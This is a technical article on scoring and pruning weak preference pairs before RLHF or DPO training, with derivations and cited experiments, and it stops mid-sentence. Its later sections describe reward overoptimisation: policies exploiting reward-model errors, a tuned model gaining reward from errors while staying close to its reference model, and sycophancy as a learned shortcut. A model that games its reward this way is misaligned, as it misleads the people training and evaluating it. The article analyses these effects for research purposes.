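# Scoring preference data by signal quality and pruning weak examples before training

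## Preference pairs, how models learn from them, and what makes a pair weak

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs near the end of a language model's training, once it can write fluently and follow instructions, to make it more likely to give answers people prefer. Pruning the dataset means scoring each pair by how much useful signal it carries and removing the lowest-scoring pairs before training on the rest.

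The labels come from paid annotators, users of chat services and, very often, other language models acting as judges. Public datasets range from about 10,000 to 300,000 pairs (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). Comparisons became popular partly because picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing an expert one.

A pair from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs, serves as a running example. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reprints it. The prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. One response explains that hyenas have none because they are animals, and the other puts the number at around 100. A language model scored them 10 and 2, so the first became the chosen response and the second the rejected one.

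Standard training methods then discard the two scores and keep only the order, so they treat a pair with scores of 10 and 2 the same as a pair with scores of 7.5 and 7. The order itself can also be wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a label "a situated record of comparative judgment", not a direct measurement of quality.

### Two routes from pairs to a tuned model

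Both routes start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns hidden scores into the odds of winning a contest. Chess ratings rest on the same idea. Suppose each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

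If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. This curve has some empirical support. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites measurements in which the accuracy of trained preference models with a hundred million to ten billion parameters roughly followed it.

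The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Each pair adds this much to the reward model's loss:

$$\ell_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. Training lowers the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

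There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model as it is: the system samples $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's own parameters so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the model can drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

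Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model, which gives the second route, DPO. They begin with the exact solution to the objective above. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

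The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward term disappears, because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both responses. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

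$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. The pair's implicit margin, $m$, is $\beta$ times the amount by which the chosen response's $s(y)$ exceeds the rejected response's. The external margin is the score that a separate reward model or judge gives the chosen response, minus the score it gives the rejected one. For the hyena pair, the external margin is 8.

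*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins on UltraFeedback. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones, and vice versa, so the choice of margin can change which pairs score as weak. Implicit margins from models of one billion and three billion parameters, however, matched closely. (The paper's implicit margin leaves out $\beta$, which changes the scale but not the ranking.)

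*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO restrains drift through the reference model in its loss rather than through a separate penalty. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strict this restraint is. To reach an implicit margin of 3, training has to shift the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by $3/\beta$. That is 30 units of natural logarithm when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 300 when it is 0.01. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from its starting point before the loss flattens out. Pang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01, as did Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*.

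### How hard each pair pulls

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so a pair matters to the extent that it contributes to the gradient. For DPO the contribution is easy to work out. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

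The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, but the weights spread out after that.

| Implicit margin | Probability the model gives to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
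|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair with a margin of −3 has about twenty times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3 (the exact ratio is $e^3$). A model that has learned the hyena fact might rank that pair correctly with a margin of 3. If the data also contains a copy of the pair with its labels swapped, the correct copy has a weight of 0.05 and the swapped copy 0.95, and they push in exactly opposite directions. It would take about twenty correct copies to offset one swapped copy and hold the margin at 3.

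Comparisons between different pairs are less exact because the size of the bracketed term also varies. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyzes the gradient and finds that DPO also makes large updates when the model gives both responses a low probability.

The weighting is useful when labels are right, because the model then has most to learn from the pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without it, and their language model could degenerate into nonsense. But Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that when a label is wrong, the weight rises with the model's evidence against that label, which amplifies the error. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight approaches one and stays there. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that none of the existing DPO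 variants it examines reduces the influence of an extreme mislabelled pair to zero.

Reward models have the same problem. Their loss has the same form, so the weight on a pair is again $\sigma$ of minus the gap in scores, and a wrong label gets the most weight when the reward model has otherwise learned the right order.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) observes that preference data enter DPO only through the distribution of margins. This helps show why gradient size is an unreliable measure of a pair's value. A pair with a margin of −3 gets a gradient weight of 0.95 whether it is a good pair the model has yet to learn, a pair with a swapped label, or a comparison the model cannot get right.

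### Six kinds of weak pair

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, call a pair low-quality when its prompt or responses are poor or its label is unreliable. A careful reader could find most of these faults by looking at the pair. The definition leaves out pairs that look good but are useless for training a particular model.

The most obvious fault is a wrong label. If the labels on the hyena pair were swapped, 100 chloroplasts would become the better answer. Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of preferences are noisy, and they derive how random flips affect DPO at its optimum. If people would pick the better response with probability $p$, and a share $\eta$ of labels flips at random, the model's probability for that response settles at $p + (1-2p)\eta$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.2$, that is 0.74. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but its margin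 falls from about 2.2 to about 1.0, less than half of what it should be.

A pair can also be weak because its two responses are nearly tied. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a creative replacement for the word "INSERT" in a sentence about adding ideas to a brainstorming session. Both responses use "INFUSE", and they differ in one preposition, "into" or "to". The judge gave each an 8, but the dataset still labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. A reader could defend either ranking, since "into" is better English and "to" leaves the rest of the sentence as the prompt had it. Pang and colleagues report that the scores differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs.

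Wrong labels are hard to detect when the two responses are nearly tied. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove a limit on what one annotation can reveal. Suppose a detector is given the exact true margin $d$ and a single label, and a flip is as likely as not beforehand. Its chance of misjudging whether the label is flipped is still $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 50 per cent at a margin of 0, 27 per cent at 1 and 5 per cent at 3. Errors on clear pairs can therefore be found, at least in principle, but finding errors on close pairs requires more labels.

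In some ties, annotators have no preference but must choose an answer anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives routine greetings as an example. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that even with several annotators, a forced choice hides whether a split vote reflects lasting differences of taste or indifference.

Similar wording between two responses is a poor guide to whether a preference pair is weak. Shen and colleagues compared reward models trained on pairs with dissimilar responses to models trained on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but the choice made little difference for models with a billion or more.

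In a third kind of weak pair, both responses are poor. Say the prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Celsius, and the responses are 90 and 50. The label correctly favours 90, and a judge might well report a large external margin, but DPO still takes a wrong answer as its positive example. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen response is the main driver of DPO's results and that the quality of the rejected one matters much less. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) explains that if good chosen responses are rare, little in the gradient directly raises the probability of good responses.

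Pang and colleagues found a weaker effect. They trained models on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score, and on 2,000 in which both had the same low score. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. After correction for length, Llama-3-8B won 2.7 per cent of comparisons when trained on the high-quality pairs and 2.9 per cent when trained on the low-quality ones; Mistral-7B won 4.2 and 3.3 per cent. But every pair was also a tie, so the experiment reveals little about pairs in which the chosen response is bad and the rejected one is worse. Such pairs probably do less harm to a reward model, because it has to rank bad answers too and its loss never raises the probability of the chosen text.

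A pair can also be flawless but redundant. Among UltraFeedback's widest margins are the hyena question, a question about how long a cat's egg takes to hatch, and a request to name a rhino that lives in the air. All of them teach a model to correct a false premise. Once the model does so reliably, another such pair has a large positive margin and a weight near 0.05, so training on it mostly wastes computation. In the extreme case that Shen and colleagues describe, a language model has already been through RLHF on the same dataset, so those pairs should be worth less to it as reward-model training data. Fresh pairs can be redundant too. Deng and colleagues saw gains of roughly 3 per cent from a selected quarter of the pairs that their models generated during training.

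At the other end are pairs beyond the model's ability. For example, two long proofs might be identical except that one divides by zero in the fourth line. One proof is clearly better and the label is right, but a small model may have no features that separate the two. Gao and colleagues looked for such pairs by measuring each pair's loss on models that had not trained on it. To check whether the hardest pairs were mislabelled, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of a small, carefully curated dataset. Performance did not recover, which rules out most of the hard labels being wrong. A minority could have been, since flipping every label also spoils the correct ones. The larger model benefited from more of the hard pairs. A model of 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64 per cent of the data, and one of 14 billion with the easiest 81 per cent.

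In the last kind of weak pair, an incidental feature drives the label, which is the hardest problem to spot in a single pair. For example, two responses give the same correct advice, one in 40 words and one in 200, and the annotator picks the longer because it looks more thorough. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) lists length and confident wording among such superficial cues. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) deliberately reproduces the problem by flipping labels according to response length so that the data favour shorter answers.

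Any one of these labels may be defensible, but hundreds of them biased in the same direction do damage, because a shared bias does not cancel out as the dataset grows, as random mistakes tend to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk extend the point to annotators' working conditions. If stress changes what annotators reward, and many of them work under the same stress, averaging their votes preserves the distortion. The two researchers present this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it, but they have not yet measured the effect.

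The table sorts the six kinds of weak pair by where the weakness lies. The last column gives the implicit margin to expect partway through training. These margins are tendencies that follow from the loss, and individual pairs will deviate from them.

| Kind of weak pair | Where the weakness lies | Implicit margin to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The data | Negative, once other pairs have taught the right order |
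| Near tie | The data | Close to zero |
| Both responses poor | Mostly the data | Any value |
| Already learned or redundant | The model and the rest of the dataset | Large and positive |
| Beyond the model's ability | The model | Near zero or negative |
| Incidental feature | The data | Positive, once the model has picked up the feature |

"Mostly" is there because an answer that would make a strong model worse can still improve a weak one. A wrong label and a pair that is too hard for the model can produce the same negative margin, but the wrong label needs correcting, while the hard pair may only need a larger model. Pairs with an incidental feature look healthy by this measure, so a filter that keeps pairs with high implicit margins will tend to keep them.

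### The steps of the task

1. Choose what to count as signal. It could be agreement with a trusted judge, a wide margin, a suitable level of difficulty or a measured effect on the trained model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) starts from the measured effect: how validation performance changes when a model trains with a given pair and without it. The choice decides which weak pairs the score can find at all.

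2. Score every pair, ideally by more than one method, given how poorly external and implicit margins agree.

3. Cut the lowest-scoring pairs. Removal is the simplest treatment, but a developer can also flip a suspect label or give the pair less weight.

4. Protect rare cases before the cut becomes final. This means checking the data slice by slice, where a slice is a subset that shares a topic, a language, an annotator group or a type of risk. A correct pair in a language the judge handles badly can score as low as a pair with a wrong label.

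5. Retrain and compare. Yeh and Li tune the same base model on the original data and on the cleaned data, then compare the two results head to head and by average gold reward, a score from a more trusted reward model. It is worth adding a run on a random subset of the same size as the cleaned one. Otherwise there is no way to separate the benefit of choosing good pairs from the effect of simply training on fewer.

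## Why weak pairs may cost more when optimisation is stronger

The comparison between pruned and unpruned data can come out differently depending on how hard the developer then optimises. The same reward model might choose the best of 4 responses or the best of 10,000. Weak pairs may do more damage when the choice is wider, and the argument for this has four steps:

1. Weak pairs put errors into the learned reward, so some responses get a higher reward than their quality deserves.
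2. Stronger optimisation selects those overestimated responses more often.
3. Pruning weak pairs removes some of the errors.
4. So the benefit of pruning grows with optimisation strength.

In a simple mathematical model, weak pairs do more harm when optimisation is stronger, though in a weaker sense than this sounds. Outside that model, the conclusion depends on what kind of error the weak pairs cause and whether pruning adds its own errors.

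### Best-of-n selection with independent errors

Suppose the true quality $V$ of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The reward is $R = V + X$, where $X$ is a normally distributed error, also with mean zero, that has nothing to do with quality. The correlation between reward and quality is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}}$$

Smaller errors mean a higher $\rho$. Best-of-n selection returns the response with the highest $R$. Write $m_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected reward is $m_n$ times the standard deviation of $R$, which equals $\sigma_V/\rho$. Only part of that reward is quality, because for normal variables $\mathbb{E}[V \mid R = r] = \rho^2 r$. Multiplying the two gives

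$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = \rho^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_V}{\rho} \cdot m_n = \rho\, m_n\, \sigma_V$$

The expected gain is therefore $\rho\, m_n$ standard deviations of quality. The table shows what happens if pruning raises $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.7. Its second column is the KL divergence between best-of-n output and the model's ordinary output, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this divergence to measure how strong the selection is.

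| $n$ | Divergence (nats) | $m_n$ | Quality at $\rho = 0.6$ | Quality at $\rho = 0.7$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 1.98 | 0.28 |

The absolute gain in quality from using the better reward model instead of the worse one nearly triples between $n = 4$ and $n = 256$, while the relative gain stays at one-sixth. Matching the better model's quality with the worse one also takes proportionally more samples as $n$ grows, about 31 to match 16 and about 1,200 to match 256.

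Step 2 holds exactly in this model. The winner's reward exceeds its true quality by $m_n(1-\rho^2)/\rho$ standard deviations on average. At $\rho = 0.6$, this gap is 1.1 for $n = 4$ and 3.0 for $n = 256$. But the winner's average quality never falls as $n$ grows, so the errors only waste some of the selection effort.

To raise $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.7, pruning would also have to cut the variance of the error by 41 per cent, which is a large reduction. Some of that variance comes from the reward model being small or having too little data, and removing pairs can't fix either.

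### Rare, large errors

Quality can fall as $n$ grows if the reward model's errors are rare and huge. Suppose the reward model with $\rho = 0.6$ also gives an enormous reward to a phrase that appears in one in 1,000 responses, and that these responses are of average quality. The chance of drawing at least one such response, which would then be selected, is 0.4 per cent with $n = 4$, about 23 per cent with $n = 256$ and about 63 per cent with $n = 1{,}000$. Expected quality is then 0.62 at $n = 4$, 1.31 at $n = 256$ and 0.72 at $n = 1{,}000$, where it would have been 1.94 without the flaw.

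If a few mislabelled pairs caused that flaw, removing them would improve the result by almost nothing at $n = 4$ and by more than one standard deviation at $n = 1{,}000$. The relative gain grows along with the absolute one. People who make the argument seem to have this case in mind, and it requires a particular kind of error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether quality falls in this way depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average quality of responses whose reward exceeds a threshold falls back to that of unselected responses as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high reward almost always comes from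 a very large error. If the errors are independent of quality and have a light enough tail, as normally distributed errors do, selection keeps raising quality for as long as better responses exist.

A KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors. A policy can shift a tiny probability, about $c/t$, onto responses with a reward above $t$. This raises its average reward by about $c$, while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. A tuned model can therefore stay very close to the reference model even when all of its extra reward comes from errors.

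Real reward models look better than this worst case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a reward model called Starling, and the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would require more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, their reassuring result for light tails requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably are not.

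### Random flips and shared biases

Label noise can produce either kind of error, harmless scatter or a lasting distortion, depending on whether the mistakes agree with each other. Random flips of fewer than half the labels weaken a preference without reversing it, as the formula from Liang and colleagues showed for DPO. To measure the loss, code a label as +1 if it favours response A and −1 if it favours response B. If people prefer A with probability $p$, the average label is $2p - 1$, and flips at rate $e$ turn it into

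$$(1-e)(2p-1) - e(2p-1) = (1-2e)(2p-1)$$

The signal shrinks to $1-2e$ times its original size. Individual labels still vary about as much as before, at least on close pairs, so reaching the same precision takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Flip rate $e$ | Signal left | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
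| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Halving every reward leaves the same winner in best-of-n selection, so shrinkage alone does no harm. The harm comes from scatter in the rewards, which more data averages out.

Tests on reward models are consistent with this. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of labels at random, their reward models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. At the low end of that range, a model that peaked at 70 per cent accuracy would drop to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 25 per cent random noise, and it averaged 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank responses correctly. With fully random labels, the average fell to 0.532.

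That is mild damage for so many wrong labels, which weakens step 1 for random mistakes. Near ties may do more harm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the fifth of the data with the lowest preference strength significantly hurt a reward model's performance on its test set.

A bias shared across labels can reverse a preference that random flips at the same rate would only weaken. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, so the average label is 0.2, counting +1 for A and −1 for B. Now let 30 per cent of the labels go to the longer response regardless of quality, and let B be the longer one. The average label becomes $0.7 \times 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.16$. A reward model trained on these labels ranks B above A, and more data with the same bias only increases its confidence. Random flips at the same 30 per cent rate would have left the average at +0.08, which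 still favours A. Length bias is a realistic example. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) discusses verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as shortcuts in reward learning.

Pruning helps with a bias shared across the labels only if the scorer doesn't have the same bias. A scorer that also favours length will assign a wide margin to pairs where a long, worse response won, and will keep them. It will mark pairs where a short response won as doubtful. After pruning, the remaining labels agree with the scorer more often than before, and the reward model favours length more strongly.

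Stronger optimisation also makes this kind of error worse, for a reason the normal model leaves out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe a reward model trained only on lengths at which longer answers were better. It keeps giving higher rewards to longer answers, so optimisation leads the policy to write answers that are longer than is useful.

### How gold reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton designed the experiment that most later work on this question copies. Human labels were too expensive for what they wanted to measure, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the annotators' place and its score served as the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of them. Then they optimised language models against the small reward models and tracked the gold reward. It rose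 at first and later fell, even as the small model's own score kept climbing. They call this overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early slope and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains reverse. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to $n = 60{,}000$. In their interpretation, independent noise, as in the normal model, lowers $\alpha$, while $\beta$ mostly reflects the policy moving away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on.

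Every label in this experiment was correct, in that it marked the response with the higher gold reward as better. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without mislabelled pairs, and removing all such pairs would not eliminate it.

The results on data size weigh against heavy pruning. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, while a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially. So a developer who prunes a small dataset can't make up the loss by repeating the remaining pairs.

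Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared training on clean labels with training on data in which 25 per cent of the pairs were mislabelled. They used ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. With best-of-n selection up to $n = 12{,}500$, a divergence of about 8.4 nats, ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores prevented overoptimisation with clean labels, but not with noisy ones.

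This is decent support for the first two steps of the argument, because at high optimisation strength, repairing the reward helped more when the labels were worse. It is more limited as evidence about pruning. Ensembles are a different repair, and the 75 per cent figure is large partly because the noisy baseline was low.

Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) had people evaluate a model at two points in ordinary training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model had improved by step 79 but declined severely by step 158, even though its reward rose throughout. In a separate test, 15 per cent label noise lowered the gold reward of every algorithm.

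Divergence figures in nats on all these curves are comparable only within one method, because reinforcement learning requires far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. A claim that pruning helps above 5 nats, for example, would be meaningless unless the method was specified.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. The smallest model began to overoptimise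 almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO or SLiC.

In the runs that allowed the most divergence, the model did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. If training on all the pairs overshoots the peak, training on even a random quarter of them will look like an improvement. So if a developer prunes 75 per cent of the pairs and sees a higher win rate, the gain may come from stopping training earlier rather than from removing weak pairs. A developer could check this by training on a random subset of the same size or by evaluating intermediate checkpoints of the full run.

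Held-out accuracy can't replace such checks. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relation between the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs and the quality of the model's summaries.

They also measured how much of the implicit reward a response's length could explain, and the share was larger when the divergence budget was small. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a small divergence budget relies on the simplest features available. A length bias in the data could then affect lightly optimised models most, the reverse of what steps 1 and 2 predict. However, the share of reward that length explains doesn't measure lost quality, and the heavily optimised models had moved further overall.

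### Whether pruning removes the errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) provide the most direct test of step 3 in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a 770-million-parameter model by DPO on summarisation and dialogue, with an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise flipped labels at a fixed rate. Stochastic noise sampled each label with Bradley-Terry odds, so mistakes fell mostly on close pairs. Gaussian noise added random errors to the gold scores before comparing them, which also affected close pairs most.

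All three types of noise did about the same harm at a given rate. Below 30 per cent noise, another 10 percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The factor $1-2e$ explains much of this. Going from 10 to 20 per cent random flips cuts the signal by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while going from 40 to 50 per cent removes the remaining 0.2. At 45 per cent noise, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time.

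The often-quoted 30-point drop therefore reflects very noisy data. In a planning task reported in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate against a PaLM 2 model fell only from 83.0 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped to 81.5 per cent with 20 per cent flipped and 79.6 per cent with 30 per cent flipped.

Next, Gao, Alon and Metzler computed a confidence for each pair from the difference between its gold scores and dropped pairs below a threshold without replacing them. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data but improved results for stochastic and Gaussian noise at every noise rate and on both tasks. It did not help with random flips. A threshold of 0.99 made all results worse because it left too little data.

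The filter failed on random flips, leaving the noise rate the same at every threshold. Its confidence therefore evidently depended on the size of the gap between the gold scores and not on which response the label favoured. If it had compared the labels with the gold scores, it would have caught every flip. Removing close pairs helps when mistakes cluster among them, but random flips are just as common among clear pairs. The filter also had an advantage that nobody has in practice, since it used the same scores that defined quality in the final test.

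Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried to reduce the damage from noise by raising DPO's $\beta$, which weakens optimisation. If noise does more harm under strong optimisation, this should have helped, but in general it didn't, and in some cases the results got worse. Their default $\beta$ was already 0.5, fifty times the 0.01 that Pang and colleagues used, so the model may never have moved far enough from the reference model for overoptimisation to set in. This explanation is a guess, so for now the result counts as evidence against the argument when optimisation is weak.

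Pruning can also work without access to gold scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method that drops examples while the reward model trains. It uses scores for single responses, not pairs. It compares each label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and leaves out the examples that fit worst. It worked best when the share dropped roughly matched the noise rate, so about 30 per cent for data with 30 per cent noise.

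Pan and colleagues then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary reward-model training, SelectiveRM raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on a second benchmark called FFT. These gains are modest, and the experimenters had injected the noise themselves. Pan and colleagues concede that the method could fail when noise imitates a systematic pattern. A shared bias creates this kind of noise because it leads to similar mistakes on similar texts.

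### When pruning creates new errors

The main objection is that pruning leaves parts of the data thinly covered, which optimisation can also exploit. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that thin coverage can cause this problem, using a small example with three possible responses. The data cover the best response, A, very well, but contain only one comparison between A and a poor response, C. If their true rewards differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives C a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison by luck. When it does, DPO treats the label like any other and raises the probability of C relative to A. The trained model then falls more than 0.15 short of the best achievable one, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This happens with a probability of at least 10 per cent, whatever the dataset size or $\beta$.

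The reverse mistake can also happen. A good response that the data barely covers can lose its only comparison by chance, and training then makes a good starting model worse. Rashidinejad and Tian show that keeping the trained model close to the starting model does not prevent either mistake.

Pruning can make a misleading result more likely. Suppose the data hold three independent comparisons between A and C, and the chance that C wrongly wins the majority is 18 per cent. If a filter keeps one of the three at random, the chance of a misleading result rises to 27 per cent, although the remaining pair is as reliable as before. Removing all three would be safer in this example, at least under DPO, which would then have no evidence about C and would leave it near its original probability. Removing them might be more dangerous with a separate reward model, because reinforcement learning generates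 new responses, including C, and the reward model has to extrapolate when scoring responses unlike any in its data.

Pruning might raise $\alpha$ in the overoptimisation curves by removing noise and raise $\beta$ by reducing coverage. As an invented example for best-of-n selection, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for the full data, and $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ after pruning. The pruned data give the higher gold reward up to a divergence of 4 nats, or about $n = 150$. At 9 nats, the gold reward is 1.05 with the pruned data and 1.20 with the full data. The benefit of pruning would then shrink and turn into a loss as optimisation got stronger, which is the opposite of step 4.

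How much the loss of data costs by itself is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derive and test a law for the best achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The $\log M$ comes from a coverage argument. If a response appears in no comparison, the data carry no information about it, so in their model a policy can gain only by choosing among responses that do appear, of which there are at most $2M$. To test the law, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on them, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with $n$ up to 8,192. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results closely. It also held when they sampled the labels with Bradley-Terry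 odds, which made 33.6 per cent of them differ from the clean ones.

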